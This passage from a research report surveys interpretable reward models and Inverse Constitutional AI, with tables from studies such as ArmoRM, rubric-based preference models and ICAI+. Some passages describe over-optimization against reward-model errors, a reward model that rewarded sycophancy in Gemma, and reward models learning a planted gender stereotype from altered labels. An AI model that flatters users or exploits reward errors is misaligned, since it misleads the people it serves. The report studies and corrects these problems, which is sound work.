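where r_c(a) is reply *a*'s rescaled rating on feature *c*, and λ_c is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum in place of the neural network's score.

Here is one comparison with three features and invented numbers. A rating of 2 means two standard deviations above the average reply.

| Feature | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Weight × (A − B) |
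|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Factuality | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Readability | 0.3 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The total is −0.3, so the probability that people prefer A is sigmoid(−0.3), or about 43%. A's gain from detail cancels its loss on factuality, so B is favored because A is less readable. An ordinary reward model would give the −0.3 without the three parts.

### How they compared with ordinary reward models in 2023

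Go and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies, and 20,000 from SHP, which ranks people's replies to Reddit posts. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL into an ordinary reward model.

They were especially interested in over-optimization. When developers select or train for high scores, they increasingly get replies that score well because of the reward model's errors. To measure this, the researchers used a large existing reward model in place of human annotators to label the pairs, and each method learned from those labels. A small language model then generated up to 256 replies to each prompt, and the researchers picked the one that the learned model scored highest. Choosing from more replies means stronger optimization. If the learned model is sound, the large reward model's score for the chosen reply should rise along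 with the learned model's own score. The last two columns below give the rank correlation between the two scores as the number of replies grew.

The win rate comes from a separate test that used the original human labels. It is how often Claude 2 preferred the learned model's choice among 16 replies over a random reply from the same 16.

| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF (%) | Win rate, SHP (%) | Correlation, HH-RLHF | Correlation, SHP |
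|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features, GPT-3.5 ratings | 81.0 | 67.2 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 features, Flan-T5 ratings | 74.2 | 58.0 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary reward model | 58.8 | 56.4 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The feature-based models also generalized better. After training on 10,000 pairs, they stayed closer than the ordinary model did to reward models trained on larger and more varied data. Go and colleagues think that a model with only 14 weights can fit few accidental patterns in its training pairs. In support of this, two feature-based models trained on separate sets of pairs kept agreeing with each other under strong optimization, while two ordinary models diverged.

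The margins in the table overstate the advantage of the feature-based models, though. GPT-3.5's figures come from a milder test with at most 16 replies per prompt, and its win rates come from a single run. The researchers also suggest that the ordinary model may have had too few pairs to learn from. A reward model trained on more data had a win rate of 82.9% on HH-RLHF, slightly above that of the best feature-based model. The replies came from a model with 780 million parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how today's reward models would compare.

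It is also unclear how much the list of features contributed. With Flan-T5 as the rater, the helpfulness rating alone had a win rate of 70.7% on HH-RLHF. The six most important features reached 75.4% and all 14 reached 74.2%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. A single helpfulness rating from a language model therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the ordinary model.

Go and colleagues did not report accuracy on unseen pairs. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same 14 features and got 68.9% on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fitted a similar regression to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using 23 features such as which reply is more truthful or more empathetic. It reached 71.3%, against about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the 23 features achieved about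 97% of the reward model's gain over chance.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

In Go and colleagues' model, each feature counts equally whatever the user asks. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered this too rigid, because safety should matter a great deal when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it asks for help with math. Their reward model, ArmoRM, works in three steps:

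1. **Rate the reply.** The researchers froze an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and added a layer that predicts 19 ratings, including correctness, honesty, safety, code style and verbosity. The layer learned from datasets in which people or GPT-4 had rated replies on such attributes.
2. **Correct for length.** Most of the ratings rise with verbosity. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.
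3. **Weigh the ratings.** A small "gating" network reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reply's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. The gating network learned from preference pairs.

Suppose one reply is a refusal, rated 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and another explains how to open a lock, rated 0.9 and 0.2. If the user wants to break into a house, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, so the refusal scores 0.84 and the explanation 0.34. For a question from a locksmith's exam, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, so the explanation scores 0.83 and the refusal 0.28. Fixed weights would rank the same reply higher in both cases.

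ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It improved most on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and on hard chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8). Wang and colleagues credit both the ratings and the gate, but they did not test either without the other. The ratings also added a lot of training data, as they did in Li's tree-based reward model, so the benefit of prompt-dependent weights alone is unknown.

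The loss of legibility is easier to see. A person can read the 19 weights for any one prompt, but the layer sizes in the paper imply that the gating network has about 6 million parameters, so nobody can say how much safety counts in general. An auditor would have to try many prompts and look for patterns in the weights, much as TREPAN had to query its network. The weights for a single prompt can also mislead. They omit the length correction, which acts as a penalty on verbosity. They also include helpfulness twice, because two datasets rated it under different instructions, and the gate can split its weight between the two versions.

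The ratings come from a neural network. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that each attribute score in models like this remains opaque and that attribute ratings are expensive to collect. They take their features from inside the network, an approach that a later section covers. Named outputs did not make the network's internal workings more consistent either. In experiments with *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, the layer at which ArmoRM's preference formed varied much more from pair to pair than in a reward model with a single score.

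### Longer lists of narrower features

Several later projects keep the weighted sum but change how researchers get the features. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) needs fewer human ratings because it requests only the most informative ones. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns weights for a bank of rubrics, and a selector picks the ones that suit each prompt. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores on separate criteria carry more information than preference labels, since the scores determine which reply wins, but knowing which reply won is not enough to work out which criteria it met.

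*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds preference models from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 rubric items, each describing one behavior, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The researchers kept the 89 items that varied enough across their test replies or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scored the replies on each item and separately ranked them by how well they followed the whole constitution. A regression then found the 89 weights that best predicted the rankings. The researchers did this with three language models.

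For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages it. Because the item had a name, the researchers noticed the problem and added a penalty. They then fine-tuned Gemma on the replies that the corrected reward scored highest. When asked to rate a text, the new model was much less influenced by whether the user claimed to like it, even for types of text absent from its training data. An ordinary reward model could have rewarded sycophancy without anyone noticing before training.

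### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Building a readable model and explaining an unreadable one are rival approaches. In the best-known case for readable models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read from the start.

One reason is that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched perfectly could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which.

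A high-fidelity explanation can still be wrong about how the model works. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because it let the team find mistakes in the data.

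The argument about fidelity applies to every extraction method in this report, and it is hard to answer. In Gaebler and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, the reward is the weighted sum itself, so the explanation and the model are the same. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies less easily to chatbot replies. It is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. For a chatbot reply, a language model has to supply such features, and that language model is a black box. Only the last step of a feature-based reward model, the weighted sum, meets Rudin's standard.

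### What nobody thought to list

Critics of Rudin usually object that a fixed list of features misses whatever its writers didn't think of, whereas a neural network can find unexpected patterns. Rudin answers that a readable model may be able to use the same patterns, but concedes that building one takes effort and expertise. Readable models also make omissions easier to spot. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Many judges may not know this, but they would see it at once in a transparent model.

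Omitting features seems to have little effect on accuracy. Bravansky and colleagues compared Go and colleagues' 14 features with 50 that a program had found in the data. The program's features did slightly worse on HH-RLHF (68.1% against 68.9%) and two points better on SHP (67.9% against 65.9%).

Accuracy is an average, however, and an auditor often cares most about a pattern that affects few pairs. For example, Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals. None of the 14 features covers refusals or harm. In a model fitted to those votes, the pattern would probably appear as a preference for helpful, detailed replies, and the weights would look harmless. Comparing the readable model with a neural network, as Agrawal and colleagues do, could help find such gaps.

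Leaving a feature out of the rubric can also keep a reward model from learning a bias. Gaebler and colleagues had language models recommend a person one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed some of the preference labels to favor the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotype, and chatbots trained on them made stereotyped recommendations, even for movies. The rubric-based reward model barely changed. Its rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender a job suits, so the regression had almost no way to represent the stereotype.

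A short list of features keeps out bad patterns as well as good ones. Gaebler and colleagues warn that developers cannot directly control any behavior missing from the rubric, and that training may push the chatbot toward it. Their experiments tested this only mildly, because the researchers selected replies from a fixed set instead of letting the chatbot search for high-scoring ones.

### What a weight means when a language model does the rating

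Go and colleagues fitted their model to HH-RLHF twice, once with each rater. The preference pairs and the questions were the same, but some of the weights were very different:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 ratings | Weight with Flan-T5 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

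The readability weight describes how people's choices vary with Flan-T5's readability ratings once the other 13 features are taken into account. The second column on its own therefore doesn't show that people dislike readable replies.

A small weight does not show that a feature is unimportant, partly because most of the ratings are positively correlated. The regression can move weight from one feature to a similar one without predicting much worse. In the Flan-T5 model, helpfulness has only the ninth-largest weight of the 14 features, yet that rating alone achieved most of the full model's win rate.

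The rater can also be wrong. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) used language models at OpenAI to check statements about replies, such as whether a reply contains a short apology. The smallest model agreed with the researchers' labels 43.78% of the time and the largest 93.63%. We could learn very little about apologies from a weight on the smallest model's answers.

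Mu and colleagues found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones, and a person can check for an apology much more easily than for helpfulness. Some features need more than a careful question. Gaebler and colleagues first measured sycophancy by looking for signs such as praise, but praise is sometimes deserved. They then had the rater get a second reply to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and check whether the verdict changed. Some sycophancy remained even with a heavy penalty on this measure, partly because of rating errors.

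An easy precaution is to fit the weights with two different raters and rely only on the weights that barely change. In Go and colleagues' model, the weights on detail and factuality barely change, but the weight on readability changes more.

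## Inverse Constitutional AI: principles written from preference pairs

The weights in a feature-based model come from preference pairs, but the list of features usually comes from somewhere else, such as a researcher's judgment or a published constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) has a language model write the list from the pairs themselves. Findeis and colleagues define the problem as finding the constitution *c* that maximizes

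agreement(original labels, labels from an LLM judge that follows *c*),

where *c* has at most *n* principles and agreement is the share of matching labels. The limit on *n* matters because a constitution of unlimited length could simply list the winner of every pair.

### Five steps

One candidate principle in the experiments was "Select the response that provides a numbered list format". It could, for example, have come from a pair in which the annotator preferred a recipe in numbered steps to the same recipe in a paragraph.

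1. **Generate.** A language model receives one labeled pair at a time and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. By default it does this with two prompts. One simply requests likely reasons. The other adds that the annotator was looking for bad responses, because a single prompt rarely produced rules that favor good traits as well as rules that favor bad ones. The recipe pair produces the numbered-list rule and several others.
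2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns every candidate into a vector, and a standard grouping algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into a preset number of clusters. The numbered-list rule joins near-copies that came from other pairs.
3. **Subsample.** The program keeps one candidate per cluster, picked at random. Here it happens to keep ours.
4. **Test.** A language model goes through the labeled pairs and says which response each candidate favors, or that the candidate does not apply. The program compares these votes with the labels.
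5. **Filter.** The program discards candidates with more wrong votes than right ones, and candidates that cover less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top *n*, usually five.

In Findeis and colleagues' figures for AlpacaEval, a set of 648 preference pairs, the numbered-list rule covered 79 pairs and was right on about 58 of them, for a net score of 37. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" covered 521 pairs but was right on only about 272, for a net score of 23. The list rule would rank higher despite covering far fewer pairs. If it had covered 9% of the pairs instead of 12%, the filter would have dropped it regardless of its accuracy.

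An LLM judge labels new pairs using the finished constitution, with instructions to follow any rules that apply and to choose at random if none do.

### Recovering known rules

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first used rules on which a language model should have no strong opinion, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third was the second with every label flipped. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the constitutions and did the judging, and the figures below are averages of six runs.

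| Rules behind the labels | Agreement without a constitution (%) | Agreement with a constitution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model's tastes | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| In line with the model's tastes | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Opposed to the model's tastes | 0.0 | 84.4 |

The researchers tested each constitution on the 30 preference pairs it was generated from, so the results show only that five short sentences can capture the information in the labels.

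The extracted rules also point to a likely mistake in the paper. The text says that one rule in the first dataset was to prefer green T-shirts to blue ones, but the best constitution for that dataset includes two rules in favor of blue, and the best run reached 96.7% agreement. If the labels favored green, a judge that kept choosing blue would have got the ten T-shirt pairs wrong, so the labels almost certainly favored blue.

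The number of principles mattered too. Although the labels followed three rules, constitutions with three principles averaged only 75.0%, because each principle had to capture a different rule. Five principles gave 86.7% and ten gave 90.0%. Findeis and colleagues chose five as the default.

### Why flip the labels?

Four people had labeled each AlpacaEval pair, and the researchers used the majority choice. In each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs for writing a constitution and another 65 for testing it. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo used them to judge the test pairs. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every label flipped.

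| Judge | Labels | Accuracy without a constitution (%) | Accuracy with a constitution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | Flipped | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Flipped | 35.9 | 39.5 |

With the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a constitution than without one. Developers train these models on human preferences, so the judge already shares most of the annotators' taste. It could reach 68.5% while mostly ignoring the constitution, so that score is weak evidence that the principles describe the data. With flipped labels, the judge's own taste usually leads it to the wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 26.9% without a constitution to 66.4% with one. That increase must come from the constitution, because nothing else gave the judge information about the labels.

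A larger run on all 648 pairs, with half used to write the constitution and half to test it, gave a similar result. GPT-4o reached 61.5% accuracy on the flipped labels with a constitution and 33.8% without one.

The flipped test shows less about individual principles, because a judge could do well on flipped labels by learning only to pick the worse response. Reversing GPT-4o's choices without a constitution gave 72.3% on the small flipped run, compared with 66.4% for the constitution. On the larger run, the same reversal would give about 66%. The best constitution for the flipped labels included "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", and a few rules like that may be enough to make the judge pick the worse response. Findeis and colleagues suggest that such rules can bring out an "opposite persona" in the judge, which then reverses its usual preferences even where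 no rule applies.

In the small flipped run, GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, although it used the same constitutions as GPT-4o. The researchers also gave two Anthropic models the constitution that did best on its own training pairs. Claude 3 Opus went from 24.2% to 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.9% to 59.7%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o using that constitution. The same constitution works better with some judges than with others, a problem that Clifford and colleagues later studied in detail.

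Constitutions outperformed a small reward model when there were few labels. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned PairRM, which has 400 million parameters, on the same flipped pairs, and it reached 38.5% on the small run and 50.0% on the larger one. They acknowledge that a reward model trained on much more data might outperform the constitution.

The HH-RLHF dataset provides a less artificial test because its labels conflict without anyone flipping them. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in one part and the less harmful reply in another. The researchers wrote constitutions from 100 pairs of each part and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. Each constitution beat the plain judge on its own part but transferred poorly to the other. The harmlessness constitutions all had rules against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often dealt with tone and engagement.

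### Constitutions for two people and two groups

Inverse Constitutional AI needs few labels, so Findeis and colleagues also used it to write constitutions for individuals. They picked two users of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) with different preferences, one with 12 labels and the other with 9, and generated a constitution of three principles for each. For this experiment, they told the model to propose rules specific to the conversations.

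| Labels from | No constitution (%) | User A's constitution (%) | User B's constitution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 pairs) | 83.3 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| User B (9 pairs) | 88.9 | 79.6 | 94.4 |

Each user's own constitution worked best, but the differences amount to only a few labels. For user A, the plain judge got 10 of 12 pairs right, and the constitution got 11 right in five runs and all 12 in the other. For user B, the plain judge got 8 of 9, and the constitution got one more right in half the runs. The experiment had no held-out data, and some of the principles could hardly apply to other conversations, such as a rule in one of user A's constitutions about accurately reflecting the historical timeline of the Beatles. These constitutions are summaries of a few conversations, and nobody has shown that they predict what either user would choose next.

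Findeis and colleagues then tried to explain differences between groups in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from diverse backgrounds talked with 21 language models and marked the replies they preferred. Earlier analysis had found that people born in one region (group A) ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, but it had not established why. The researchers collected 30 pairs in which group A preferred Mistral-7b to another model and 80 in which group B rejected Llama-2-7b, and wrote constitutions for each set.

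| Labels from | No constitution (%) | Group A's constitution (%) | Group B's constitution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 58.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 57.1 | 37.9 | 61.5 |

Group A's constitutions consistently favor short replies without repetition. Group B's are more mixed, but several favor more detail. As in the Chatbot Arena experiment, the researchers tested the constitutions on the same pairs they had used to write them.

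The gain for group A is large enough to take seriously, but it has at least two possible explanations. The constitution may capture group A's tastes, or it may only describe how Mistral-7b's replies differ from other models', since Mistral-7b wrote the winning reply in all 30 pairs. People outside group A who preferred Mistral-7b may have liked its brevity just as much. Running the method on their choices would show whether the taste for brevity is specific to group A.

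### Searching for biases

The method may be more useful for finding biases in a large dataset. To do this, Findeis and colleagues skipped the final constitution and kept the individual principles. They generated 400 candidates and tested them on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They then hand-picked the principles that looked like undesirable biases and had GPT-4o-mini use them to vote on about 13,000 pairs: 648 from AlpacaEval, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and 7,490 from PRISM.

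The table paraphrases five of these principles. Each cell gives the principle's accuracy on the pairs it covers, followed by its coverage, both in percent.

| Prefer a response that... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57.7 (96.9) | 57.1 (97.1) | 52.2 (80.4) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6 (17.7) | 62.3 (45.5) | 73.4 (12.2) |
| takes a definitive position with no nuance | 49.1 (31.2) | 57.1 (11.4) | 58.6 (10.8) |
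| is vague | 26.1 (23.1) | 26.8 (9.6) | 30.4 (15.7) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 58.0 (46.2) | 40.8 (10.2) | 50.0 (2.2) |

An accuracy well below 50% is also informative, because it means annotators tended to choose the response the principle did not favor. Vague replies lost about three times out of four on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Neutral replies did better than chance on PRISM, where many conversations are about controversial topics, and worse on Chatbot Arena. The preference for lists held on all three datasets.

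GPT-4o-mini found an "overly lengthy" response to vote for in 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs. It is unlikely that nearly every pair contains one, so the model was probably voting for whichever response was longer, and the principle is better read as "prefer the longer response". On AlpacaEval, the principle's 52.2% on 521 pairs is within the range of chance. The 58.6% for definitive stances on AlpacaEval is also within that range because it comes from only about 70 pairs, but the 57.1% on Chatbot Arena comes from over 580 and is much more reliable. Findeis and colleagues add that people may favor definitive replies because chatbots hedge too much, in which case the preference is a reasonable correction.

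The search found no direct evidence of social biases, such as gender bias. The researchers warn that the datasets may still contain them, because such biases are subtle and affect few pairs, and the 10% coverage rule makes principles that capture them less likely to be kept. If a bias is found, they suggest removing or rebalancing the pairs that support it, or editing the constitution and using it to produce new labels.

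*Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents an open-source toolkit for similar audits. The toolkit measures the personality traits that datasets such as PRISM and Chatbot Arena encourage, and compares models, including two widely discussed versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

### Which steps matter

Findeis and colleagues tested what each step contributed by removing or changing one step at a time and repeating the runs on the three artificial datasets and the flipped AlpacaEval labels. The figures are percent agreement with the labels, averaged over six runs.

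| Version | Unrelated rules | Shared tastes | Opposed tastes | Flipped AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7 | 92.2 | 84.4 | 66.4 |
| One neutral generation prompt | 82.2 | 89.4 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Five pairs shown at once | 83.3 | 98.3 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| No removal of duplicates | 80.0 | 93.9 | 83.9 | 70.0 |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7 | 69.4 | 31.1 | 40.8 |

Removing testing and filtering did by far the most harm. Without them, the program picked principles from the clusters at random, and the result fell below 50% on both sets of labels that oppose the model's preferences. This makes sense because one generation prompt tells the model that the annotator wanted bad responses and the other doesn't, so the pool contains many rules that contradict each other. Only comparing the rules with the labels shows which ones are right.

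The other changes had mixed effects, many of them small compared with the variation between runs. Showing the model five pairs at once, for example, helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two.

### Principles that fit choices nobody made for that reason

Findeis and colleagues, like Movva and colleagues, warn that their principles correlate with the annotators' choices and may not have caused them. Their software shows this warning whenever it produces a constitution. They also worry that when several constitutions fit equally well, someone could choose the one that makes a demographic group look bad.

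Findeis and colleagues argue that a rule that fits the data well deserves attention even if annotators didn't intend it, because a reward model trained on the same labels might learn it too. They give the example of "Select the response that includes redundant information", which appeared in constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels, although annotators surely didn't set out to reward redundancy.

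That argument is sound, but this rule may not fit the data well. It was the first rule in the best-scoring constitution, which the model wrote from 65 pairs. When GPT-4o-mini later applied a nearly identical rule to all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, the rule covered only 47 and was right on 21. That sample is small and a different model applied the rule, but the rule could easily have entered the constitution by chance. With 65 pairs, a rule needs to cover only seven to pass the filter. A worthless rule that covers seven pairs has about a 6% chance of being right on at least six, so about six in 100 such rules would look excellent.

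### Other ways to propose principles

Later researchers have mostly changed how the model generates candidates. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many of ICAI's candidates were too specific to the pair they came from, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Later steps discard candidates but never improve them, so a poor candidate can take the place of a better one. Henneking and Beger prompted the model for more general rules and replaced the random pick from each cluster with the candidate nearest its center. In a further version, they grouped pairs whose two responses differed in similar ways, then had the model write rules for three similar pairs at a time.

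The further version raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2% on 500 test pairs chosen because the two responses had clearly different quality ratings, but only from 60.65% to 60.75% on ordinary harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF. A constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on those labels, so the best extracted rules added only about four points. The judge presumably defaulted to its own standard of harmlessness whatever the constitution contained.

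An MIT thesis by Kostolansky (2024), also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had independently taken a similar approach, grouping preferences first and then writing principles for each group. It aimed to recover groups that were known in advance and did not test whether a judge could use the principles to reproduce the labels.

*AutoRule* (2025) starts with longer explanations. A reasoning model justifies each preference step by step, extracts rules from each justification separately, and merges the overlapping ones. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model debate each comparison as several personas, to capture more than one plausible reason for a choice. They turn the arguments into principles and use them with both LLM judges and decision trees. On creative tasks, this predicted preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods,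 and language models preferred the resulting constitutions. More arguments give the filter more to choose from, but they are still a model's guesses about why people made their choices, because the people left no explanation.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) replaces the guesses with reasons that annotators wrote down. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which is longer, asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotators preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one came across as snarky and dismissive. Someone working from the label alone might conclude that they wanted more detail.

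Bell and colleagues' constitution takes half of its ten principles from notes like these and half from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. They added the general statements because annotators comparing two replies rarely mention problems that current models already avoid. Words related to fairness, for instance, appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the notes. Of 51 people who compared this constitution with one from ICAI, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. But another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, showed no significant preference for either set. All 70 survey answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the new constitution, so its appeal may come mainly from the general statements. The survey did not test how well either set of principles explains the labels.

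Clifford and colleagues' version, ICAI+, repairs some weak candidates instead of discarding them. It tests candidates on a small sample and drops the poor ones early. If a candidate is right on roughly 55% to 65% of the pairs it covers, a language model rewrites it after seeing examples where it succeeded and failed. Across three datasets and six models, the accuracy of an LLM judge rose from 64.5% to 65.5%, a gain smaller than the margin of error of about two points on each figure. Individual principles improved more, with higher coverage and somewhat higher accuracy, so much of what limits the judge's accuracy must lie outside their wording.

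## Whether a list of principles fixes the decision

The better-worded principles of ICAI+ barely raised the judge's accuracy. Clifford and colleagues argue that a constitution is only part of a decision rule. It lists what matters but doesn't specify which response to choose when two principles favor different ones or when no principle applies, so whatever uses the list has to decide those cases itself.

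### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The *discoverer* proposes principles that might explain the labels, as in ICAI. The *annotator* applies each principle to each pair and votes for response A, response B, or "not applicable". The *executor* uses the constitution to make the final choice.

In ICAI, an LLM judge applies the principles, so its own contribution to the decision is easy to overlook. Clifford and colleagues' judge reads the principles and both responses, is told to consider how well each response adheres to the principles, and replies "A" or "B". The prompt doesn't explain what to do when principles conflict. Having a judge apply the whole list at once is still common practice. For example, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trains language models on rubric scores, the judge reads a whole rubric of weighted criteria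 and returns a single score.

A program can also act as the executor, using only the annotator's votes. Clifford and colleagues tried four programs: a majority vote; a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies; a decision tree that splits on the votes; and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees.

### One comparison, three answers

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A is a correct paragraph. Response B is a bulleted list of steps, one of which would damage wool. The constitution has three principles:

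| Principle | Accuracy on the pairs it covers (%) | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the response with accurate information | 70 | A |
| Prefer the response with concrete steps | 60 | B |
| Prefer the response that uses bullet points | 60 | B |

A priority vote picks A because the most reliable principle favors it. A majority vote picks B by two to one. An LLM judge may pick either, depending on how much weight it gives the rug.

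The accuracies don't settle the matter either. If the three principles make their mistakes independently, the odds in favor of A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 1.04, so A is slightly more likely to be the human choice. If the two weaker principles were 62% accurate instead of 60%, the odds would drop to 0.88 and B would be more likely. The wording of the principles contains none of this information. Independence is also doubtful, since replies with concrete steps often have bullet points.

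Conflicts like this are fairly common. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of responses from two safety datasets. On 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. On the rest, either every principle with a preference favored the same response or no principle had a preference.

### Changing only the executor

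Clifford and colleagues used 520 to 800 training pairs and 128 to 400 test pairs from each of AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They ran the whole procedure on each dataset with six language models, for 18 combinations: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. In each run, the same model was discoverer, annotator and LLM judge.

Each constitution had 30 principles. The program added them one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. This favors principles that correct each other's mistakes over near-duplicates. The table gives average percentages on test pairs over the 18 combinations, with margins of error of about 2 to 3 points for accuracy and 4 to 6 for agreement.

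| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, ICAI+ principles | Agreement with LLM judge, original principles | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

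With the original principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote disagreed on about 27 pairs in 100. Exactly one of them is right on each of those pairs, so the accuracies imply that the judge was right on about 15 and the vote on about 11. The judge's advantage is small compared with the number of decisions that depend on the choice of executor, but it is consistent, since the judge beat the majority vote in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other.

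Part of the gap comes from how the program chose the principles. The majority vote was 69.5% accurate on the training pairs. Its accuracy fell by almost nine points on the test pairs, while the judge's fell by only two. Many of the chosen principles fit a few training pairs by chance. The 30 principles in DeepSeek's constitution for AlpacaEval averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs they covered and 59% on the test pairs. More than half of them applied to no test pair. With this constitution, the majority vote still reached 61.7%, and DeepSeek as a judge reached 68.0%. Principles that applied to no test pair can't have helped the judge much, so some of its accuracy must have come from DeepSeek's own judgment of the answers.

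### How ICAI+ rewrites principles

ICAI+ changes only the discoverer's part of the work. Most of the runs used these settings:

1. **Propose.** A language model suggests principles from labeled pairs, as in ICAI. The annotator then tries each candidate on up to 100 training pairs.
2. **Drop early.** Once a candidate has gone through more than 50 pairs, the program discards it if it covers less than 2% of them. Once it has cast more than four votes, the program discards it if fewer than 55% were right.
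3. **Rewrite.** If a candidate is right between 55% and 65% of the time, the discoverer rewrites it. The prompt asks for conditions, exceptions or more precise wording that would fix the mistakes and keep the successes. The new version goes back into the pool and faces the same tests.
4. **Stop** when 50 principles have survived.

The early cut is rough. A principle with a true accuracy of 70% has about a 16% chance of being discarded because it gets at most two of its first five votes right.

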